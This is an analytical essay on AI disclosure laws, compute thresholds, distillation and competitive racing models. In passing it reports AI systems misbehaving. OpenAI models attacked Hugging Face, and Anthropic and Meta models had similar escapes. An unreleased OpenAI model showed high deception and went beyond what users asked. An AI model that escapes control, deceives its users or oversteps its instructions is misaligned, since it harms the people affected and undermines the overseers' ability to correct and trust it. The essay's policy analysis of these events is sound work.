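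California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but only from large developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The more important provision may be that a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework or making a materially false statement about it. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and outside reviewers had already found in 2025 that frameworks rarely defined acceptable risk in verifiable terms.

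Whistleblowers might tell overseers things that no company would choose to publish. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. DLA Piper notes that this part of the law covers foundation models of any size. New York's law has no such protection.

The last fallacy Shen and colleagues describe is the impact gap, in which a company publishes accurate information but nothing changes. Customers may have no better product to switch to, or companies may find a cheaper way to comply. After American law required sesame on food labels, more products listed it, partly because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than omitting it. Customer pressure is an even weaker remedy for catastrophic misuse. A business that uses a model for accounting has little reason to switch if the model's virology safeguards are poor, and an attacker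 might prefer that model. The pressure would have to come from officials, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives them the power to stop a release.

AEI nevertheless considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and colleagues argue that disclosure also gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later. That is a reasonable defence of SB 53, but those rules may come too late, because the preparation window for a given capability may last only months.

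### Compliance with the EU summary

The best direct evidence on compliance comes from Europe. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed the five summaries that developers had published by March 2026, seven months after the duty began. Most came from open-source developers. They judged that four met the Act's standard and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model did not. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, got top marks on every measure.

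Researchers supported by Mozilla found no training-data summary from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data alongside other documents, but these fell far short of the template. Mozilla has campaigned for such disclosure, but anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

Small teams complied, so cost is unlikely to explain the missing summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were exploiting the year before the Commission could impose fines. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, which may explain some of the missing summaries but not those for newer models. The March results show compliance before fines were possible, so they cannot predict compliance since August 2026.

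They also cannot show how well companies comply with safety rules. A developer may resist revealing its data because it fears lawsuits from publishers, but still be willing to report tests for biological risk.

### An attack that California's law missed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was an early test of SB 53's incident reporting. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes by their own models within days, none of which triggered the law either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

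Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the law's reliance on computing power for the omission, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident was probably also an obstacle. An incident must involve a death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to provoke deception. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and seems to have caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so the law might not have covered it even with a lower computing threshold.

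The same definition would exclude most warnings of catastrophic misuse. If a group used a model to plan a biological attack and police arrested its members before they hurt anyone, the developer would not have to tell California. Anthropic's September report on misuse of its models was valuable partly because it described attempts that the company had stopped. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and AI regulators lose that source of information if the law requires reports only after deaths.

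OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct by a model that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. These changes would probably cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but would not require reports about users who tried and failed to misuse a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

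### The problem with counting computing power

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This kind of threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained. The threshold works only if dangerous models need more computing power than harmless ones.

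According to IT之家, McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) the same day. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that many of the models used "considerably less". The figures include the later stages of training, which the RAISE Act also counts. One commenter replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26 operations.

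If that commenter is right, SB 53 applies to Anthropic as a company but not to most of its new models. A developer becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model above the threshold, but must publish reports only on models above it. A company could legally say nothing about a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

Better training methods will make this problem worse. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls to a third each year, a rate chosen for illustration. Within a few months, developers could build it with well below the current threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the same assumption, that threshold would cover such models for only about two more years. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains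 models more efficiently.

A lower threshold would also cover companies that pose little danger. When a bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations circulated in Congress in October, David Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's June framework avoids much of this by also requiring high revenue or research spending. SB 27, introduced in California on 7 December mainly to slow AI development, would apply to companies that both spent over $1 billion on frontier research in a year and had trained a model above 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

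The EU Act is more flexible. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but lets the Commission add a smaller model because of its capabilities. For misuse, a computing threshold is probably best used to decide which models need a short test for biological and hacking skills. The results could then determine which developers must file a full report. SB 53 leaves room for such a change, since it provides for a yearly review of its definitions and recommends that future laws use criteria besides computing power.

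### Foreign open-weight developers

SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers in California, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers elsewhere. New York's law could cover a foreign model that its developer operates in New York. On paper, a Chinese company could therefore owe both states a safety report.

In practice, the thresholds exclude many of these companies. Chip controls limit the computing power that Chinese developers can use, and distillation reduces how much they need. If most new Claude models fall below 10^26 operations, many Chinese open-weight models probably do too. A foreign developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue would have to report under SB 53, though the attorney general could not fine it for failing to do so. A larger developer might have no American assets the state could use to collect a fine.

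DWT explains that a business is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act if it only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model. A New York cloud company could therefore offer Kimi K3 to its customers without publishing a safety report, even if Moonshot had never written one.

AB 2013 has no computing threshold and applies to systems offered to Californians, so it covers more open-weight models than SB 53 does. However, it requires developers to disclose information about their training data, not about the dangers of their models. The EU Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It exempts free open-source models from some paperwork, but not from the training data summary, and models that pose systemic risk don't get the exemption. The Commission could order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but could not recall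 downloaded copies.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without any disclosure law, as researchers did with Kimi K2.5 when Moonshot published no safety evaluation. But they usually have to wait until the weights are released, and by then attackers have them too. A law would add most by requiring test results before the weights are released. Since American states have little power over a developer in Beijing, they might do better to require a safety report from the companies that host its models. That would put some commercial pressure on foreign developers to test earlier, though it would not stop a developer willing to distribute the weights from its own website.

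## Whether published training details help rivals and attackers

Rivals and attackers can read anything a developer publishes for overseers. How much they gain depends on what the document contains and on what they could do without it.

### Two accounts of when openness does harm

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, separately assessed openness about an AI project's science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He wrote that openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might also intensify a race between developers. He worried more about openness in science and code, because if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them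 end up close to the frontier.

Bostrom focused mostly on keeping a superintelligent AI under control, but one of his examples applies directly to misuse. If destructive microorganisms became cheap to engineer while protection against them stayed prohibitively expensive, the chance that somebody would release one would grow with the number of independent groups that had the technology.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether published research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway and can apply it, and whether defenders can afford to deploy a remedy widely. Publishing a software flaw often leads to a patch within weeks. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to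 replace the master-key system.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific insight mainly helps strong research groups. Code helps weaker groups, since a strong one could write its own from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the economic and scientific benefits, and their main examples were faked text and voices rather than mass-casualty weapons.

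They are also more cautious than Bostrom about safety research, because attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a system that detects its articles. When they used the detector to screen out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same before publishing.

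Bostrom meant techniques for controlling an AI system, which more developers could adopt without obvious harm. People who want to misuse a system can study its safeguards, so Shevlane and Dafoe's caution is the better guide here.

### Who gains from each kind of information

The table applies their questions to seven kinds of information, starting with those that favour overseers most. Nobody has measured and compared the effects, so the order is based on judgement.

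| Information | What an overseer could do with it | What a rival could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Hold the company to its promises | Copy good practice, or promise no more than others do | Very little, unless the policy describes specific defences |
| Evaluation results | Prepare for a dangerous capability | Learn what is achievable | Choose the most useful model; copy the testers' methods if the report describes them |
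| Compute totals | Check whether a legal threshold applies | Estimate the cost of catching up | Almost nothing |
| Data sources | Look for dangerous material | Collect similar data | Find dangerous material, if the list is detailed |
| Data filters | Judge whether dangerous knowledge was left out | Adopt the filter | Use a list of removed documents to retrain the model |
| Training methods | Understand where a capability came from | Build a similar model for less | Little until a rival publishes weights |
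| Code | Check technical claims, given enough expertise | Save months of engineering | Reuse small tools, but not large-scale training systems |

A training recipe is of little direct use to an individual because following it is so expensive. If a new method cut the cost of training a dangerous model from a hypothetical $100 million to $20 million, a well-funded start-up could afford it but a lone attacker still could not. Even running a finished model can require expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an estimate of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of suitable chips. An attacker could rent such hardware for a short time, but training takes far more of it for far longer.

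Details of a safeguard take almost no effort to use. If a report quotes wording that got past a filter, anyone can try it on that model or a similar one. An account of how testers drew out a dangerous answer gives a novice a worked example. O'Brien and colleagues thought that the main obstacle to undoing their training-data filter was finding the right text. A published list of the removed documents would make that easier, but a general description of the filter would not.

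*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much training methods affect model performance. It compares the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It uses a statistical model to separate the effects of computing power, methods shared across the field, and advantages specific to one company.

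At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. Because of shared improvements, a developer in late 2024 needed about one seventh of the computing power needed for the same score in early 2023. But the computing power behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold in the same data, which had a much larger effect than better methods.

Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest fixed score fell fiftyfold, and shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally. This result matters more for misuse, because an attacker needs a model good enough for the job, and that standard does not rise when the frontier advances. Published methods may therefore do little to help a rival take the lead but still greatly reduce the computing power needed to build a particular dangerous capability.

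The study did not test weapons knowledge or hacking, and the improvements it counts as shared include ideas that spread by routes other than publication. Methods may also matter more at the frontier now, since Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites research finding that many better methods bring larger proportional gains in larger training runs. If so, developers with large budgets gain the most from a published method.

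### What followed DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and described its training method. The main technique was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. DeepSeek did not release all the details, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes many attempts to reproduce the results, some of which reached comparable performance with similar procedures and openly available data. Skilled researchers evidently did not need every detail, though they could study R1's weights and outputs as well as the published description.

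Such methods had a lasting influence. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, finds that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was trained more like R1 than like DeepSeek's later V4. That resemblance does not prove that Microsoft borrowed from R1, but the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits its sources. The model's developers used an attention mechanism (the part of a network that relates words to one another) from a DeepSeek paper and drew on observations published by Moonshot's Kimi team when they set its size.

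Moonshot disclosed even more about K3. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 to changes in the model's design, training and data. Research notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, list six engineering repositories under permissive licences. They include software for spreading the model across many chips and for running the isolated virtual computers in which it practised tasks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, puts the number of those virtual computers at 51 million. A large AI company could use instructions for training on that scale, but a lone attacker could not.

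Rivals read these reports closely. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, shows that Moonshot responded directly to plans DeepSeek had published about a month earlier. Moonshot argued that if open developers kept refining models of similar size, they would converge with one another while the best closed models pulled further ahead. It chose to build a much larger model, which fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that methods alone are not enough at the frontier.

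### What distillation transfers

A rival can also learn from a model's outputs when its developer has published nothing about it. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of "illicit" distillation. *AI-assisted annotations*, by ziyunli, summarises Anthropic's February 2026 allegation that three of these companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude.

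Lambert's *How distillation is used today* explains that rivals mostly use a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning begins. They train the new model to imitate good answers to perhaps a million prompts, which helps most in subjects where its developer is weak, and a great deal of other training follows. The answers are much less useful without the stronger model's written reasoning. Closed developers usually try to hide that reasoning, so rivals look for ways to extract it from the service. It may be more useful to them than anything in a published safety report.

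Distillation may not copy a model's safeguards, because a rival can delete refusals from the examples before training on them. Dangerous skills may also transfer poorly if the original developer blocks requests that involve them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking.

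There are reasons to doubt this explanation. K3 also trailed in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and hacking filters cannot explain that. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3, though older Claude models could have. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so blocking these answers did not keep the skill out of open models for long.

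Experts disagree about how much distillation still contributes. Anthropic thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Lambert expects its influence to shrink as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance. A commenter on *Do your capabilities homework*, a LessWrong post, points out that Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 to roughly frontier level without distillation. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which one unnamed person blamed partly on better defences against distillation. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said it matched models about three or four times as large.

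Keeping training methods secret would not stop distillation, and banning it would be far too broad. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says distillation is commonly used to train this year's frontier models, often by using a large model to train a smaller one. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* urges people to distinguish ordinary distillation from breaking into or tricking a company's service.

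### How a rival's progress reaches an attacker

A published training method helps attackers mostly indirectly, when a rival developer uses it to catch up and then releases model weights that attackers can download. Developers behind the frontier have a commercial reason to release their weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that giving away K3 could spread the model well beyond what Moonshot's own computing capacity could support and help it compete with closed American models.

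An example with invented numbers shows how publishing a training method could shorten the preparation window. Three rivals are on course to reach a dangerous capability at the same time, and a newly published method would save each of them four months. Each has an independent 30% chance of both using the method and publishing the resulting weights. The chance that at least one does so is about 66%, which brings the weights forward by about 2.6 months on average. That would be a serious loss if the window were otherwise the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking. But if the rivals would have learned the method a month later anyway, publication could bring the weights forward by at most one month, and by about three weeks on average.

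Bostrom pointed out that ideas leak when staff and interns move between companies. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full weights of its language model GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that partial secrecy was futile.

But not everything leaks quickly. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to company-specific advantages. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others. Gaps this large would be surprising if every good method spread at once, though better data could explain part of them.

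Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could make that argument, just as ten developers could each defend a release on the grounds that it adds only 5% to the risk. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Departing staff take ideas mainly to other companies and seldom to terrorists, so the argument that information will leak anyway is weaker for details of safeguards, which an individual attacker might never learn without publication.

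No documented attack appears to have depended on a developer's published training details, and no study has traced a published method through a rival's open-weight model to a harmful use. The R1 and K3 cases show only that developers learn from one another. Researchers could test at little cost whether published details help attackers directly. They could give one of two teams of testers a published description of a safeguard and compare how long each team takes to bypass it.

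### Redaction, delay and confidential reporting

Redaction works best for details that would help an individual attacker. For example, a developer can publish how often testers got past its virology safeguards without revealing the questions or the wording that worked. Redaction works less well for training methods, because the R1 replications suggest that rivals can do a lot with a partial description. It also lets the company decide what outsiders may check, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

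Delaying publication is useful when someone can fix the weakness in the meantime. Security researchers usually warn a software company before they publish a flaw, and testers could do the same when they find a way round a closed model's filter. Delay achieves much less once a model's weights are public. Keeping a training method secret for even a few months could preserve much of the time available to prepare, if the idea does not leak. Bostrom adds that information released long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then even without the release. Secrecy about a method is therefore most useful shortly before a dangerous capability appears.

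Confidential reporting lets officials see the details without informing rivals, but most independent experts cannot see them either. Bostrom thought outsiders might be especially valuable for safety work, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. An agency that held several companies' safeguard details would also attract thieves, so it should collect only what its staff can use.

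A sensible rule would require developers to publish their safety policies, main test results and compute totals, and to give officials test questions and detailed filter lists in confidence. It would leave training recipes out of public reports because they help rivals more than overseers. The laws in California, New York and the EU already leave recipes out. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their recipes by choice, so narrowing those laws would do little to slow the spread of training methods.

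## Whether competition weakens safeguards

Developers study one another's methods because each wants to sell the better model. People who want to relax competition law often argue that this rivalry pushes companies to do less on safety than they should. Researchers have modelled this problem for over a decade, but they have mostly modelled accidents, and safeguards against attackers work differently.

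### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

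A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It measures how much each team minds losing, from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, which gives it a payoff of just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader only if

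s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance. Both teams want to avoid a disaster in both cases, and the second race is more dangerous only because the teams are closer together.

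### More rivals and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the best. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with e = 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
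| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, when teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Extra teams can therefore reduce the danger if capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does.

The race is always safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities, which counts against disclosure laws. But developers already know roughly where they stand from their own tests and rivals' published scores, so the realistic choice is between private and public information, the last two rows of the table. Public information is safer with the numbers used here, but Armstrong and colleagues found it more dangerous than private information at the highest level of enmity.

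Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. They also found that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close have more reason to take risks. A law requiring disclosure of unreleased models could therefore reduce competition in a race with a clear leader and intensify it in a close one.

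*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between today's companies, in which each chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A company that develops more capable models early has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only part of the danger it adds.

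In Gan's main scenario, two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three companies, spending rises to 50% and the chance to 75%. With four or five, spending reaches 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. In the three-company case, a common rule binding all three would reduce the chance to 6% and lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

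These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and adjusted the model to reproduce it. The main scenario also assumes that extra companies add danger only if they speed up. When Gan instead gave every company its own fixed amount of danger, companies sometimes slowed as rivals joined, but total risk still rose in every case calculated, from one company to five.

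Gan also found that when safety research became more productive, competing companies used some of the gain to go faster, which cancelled out about a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk.

People behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, however, the state that is behind avoids the risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Participants in a laboratory game also don't have to consider lawyers, regulators and customers, as a company does.

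### From accidents to misuse

In the race models, a disaster destroys the winner's prize, which gives every team a strong reason to be careful. A company whose model helps a terrorist might lose customers and face lawsuits, but most of the harm would fall on strangers. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore take less care against misuse than against an accident that would ruin it.

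Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's safety level, whereas an attacker can choose the least guarded model that is capable enough. If each developer has an independent 20% chance of leaving a serious gap in its safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 20% with one developer, 49% with three and 67% with five. Adding developers therefore raises the risk even if none of them weakens its safeguards in response to the others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of getting past safeguards differed widely among four leading models tested under identical conditions.

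Safeguards against misuse, however, slow a developer down less than precautions against accidents do. A company worried about an accident may have to stop training, but a filter on virology questions runs alongside a finished model. It uses some computing power and adds some testing time before release. The larger drawback of filters is often that they turn away legitimate customers, such as the Hugging Face investigators who switched to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help them. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken filters that obstruct many paying customers. This applies more to cybersecurity filters than to filters on making viruses, which few customers encounter.

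Customers reward safeguards that they can see and would suffer without. A business has good reason to avoid an AI agent that leaks its files, but little reason to check the agent's virology safeguards, and until recently it had few convenient ways to do so. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, partly to help buyers choose. The index makes safeguards easier to compare but gives customers no new reason to care about misuse.

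A good reputation can still attract users. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within days Claude topped Apple's App Store download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But that dispute was national news and concerned uses many consumers already feared. A quiet decision to strengthen or weaken a biological filter would attract far less attention.

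Lawsuits also work better for harms to individuals than for catastrophes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. These cases have identifiable victims and involve sums that a large company can pay. If a biological attack caused a pandemic, victims would have to show that a particular model had made the attack possible, and no company could compensate them all.

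An example with invented numbers shows how much this limit matters. If a weak safeguard added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. A company worth $100 billion could lose no more than that, so even if courts always held it liable, its own expected loss would be $100 million a year. It would have a financial reason to spend only up to $100 million a year on a repair that would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm.

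### Promises that depend on rivals

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy on when to hold back a model, dropping its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

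Anthropic gives competition as the reason for easing its safety restrictions, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that competition affects safety commitments. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Axios quotes a revised passage in which Anthropic promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". That condition closely resembles the two-team race, in which the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is.

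The change weakened protection against misuse less than the headlines suggested. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It still commits, whatever its rivals do, to filters, access controls and security measures for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The old promise to pause was also less firm than many believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

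The larger loss is in protection against theft. Anthropic moved a stronger security standard, meant to stop even state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, from its own future commitments to its recommendations for the industry. If competition delays this kind of security, a single theft could let someone use the model without any of the company's filters.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the update but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. The old rules also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive duties. The new version requires Anthropic to report regularly on the overall risk from its models. It also commits the company to make a significant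 effort to match any rival's better protections if the cost is similar, so competition could in principle raise standards as well as lower them.

OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. Under it, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors.

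These clauses rely on the same comparison with existing models that developers use to judge how much risk a release adds. Each company would decide for itself whether a rival's model is equally capable, and a company that is losing customers has a reason to conclude that it is.

### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that competition does not weaken safeguards. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August.

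On 7 August OpenAI also slowed the release of a model called Astra, for a reason directly related to misuse. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI defines such abilities as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

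Days before OpenAI announced further pauses on 18 August, its closest rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, and it did not join in, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI had a good deal to lose. Its pauses showed that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signers of July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter had said no company could do so because of "intense competitive pressure".

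The delay was short, but the limits on access lasted longer. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that only a small group of trusted testers could still use the model's strongest hacking abilities. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 only days before the launch. OpenAI could have used that release as an excuse to match a less careful rival, although GLM-5.3 was probably too weak to count as comparable.

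On 28 September OpenAI went further, confirming that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

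Cancelling a finished model is costly, so the decision is hard to dismiss as public relations. But it is weak evidence about misuse. An agent that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions is a bad product that harms the customer first, so market pressure should favour care. The August delay is better evidence about misuse, because a hacking tool mainly harms people who never bought it. However, OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, since it had just suffered an embarrassing incident and officials had begun to intervene in releases.

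One company's restraint has a limited effect if others continue. In Gan's scenario, a company that slowed alone to the pace of a common rule would reduce risk by only 27% as much as the rule would if it bound everyone. Restraint by the leading company may be more effective against misuse until a rival catches up. While only the leader has a dangerous capability, attackers cannot get it elsewhere, so restricting access protects people.

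### Safety scores across companies

Developers facing the same market differ in how careful they are, so competition alone does not determine their level of care. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published the scores that a panel of seven experts gave nine companies, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
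| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

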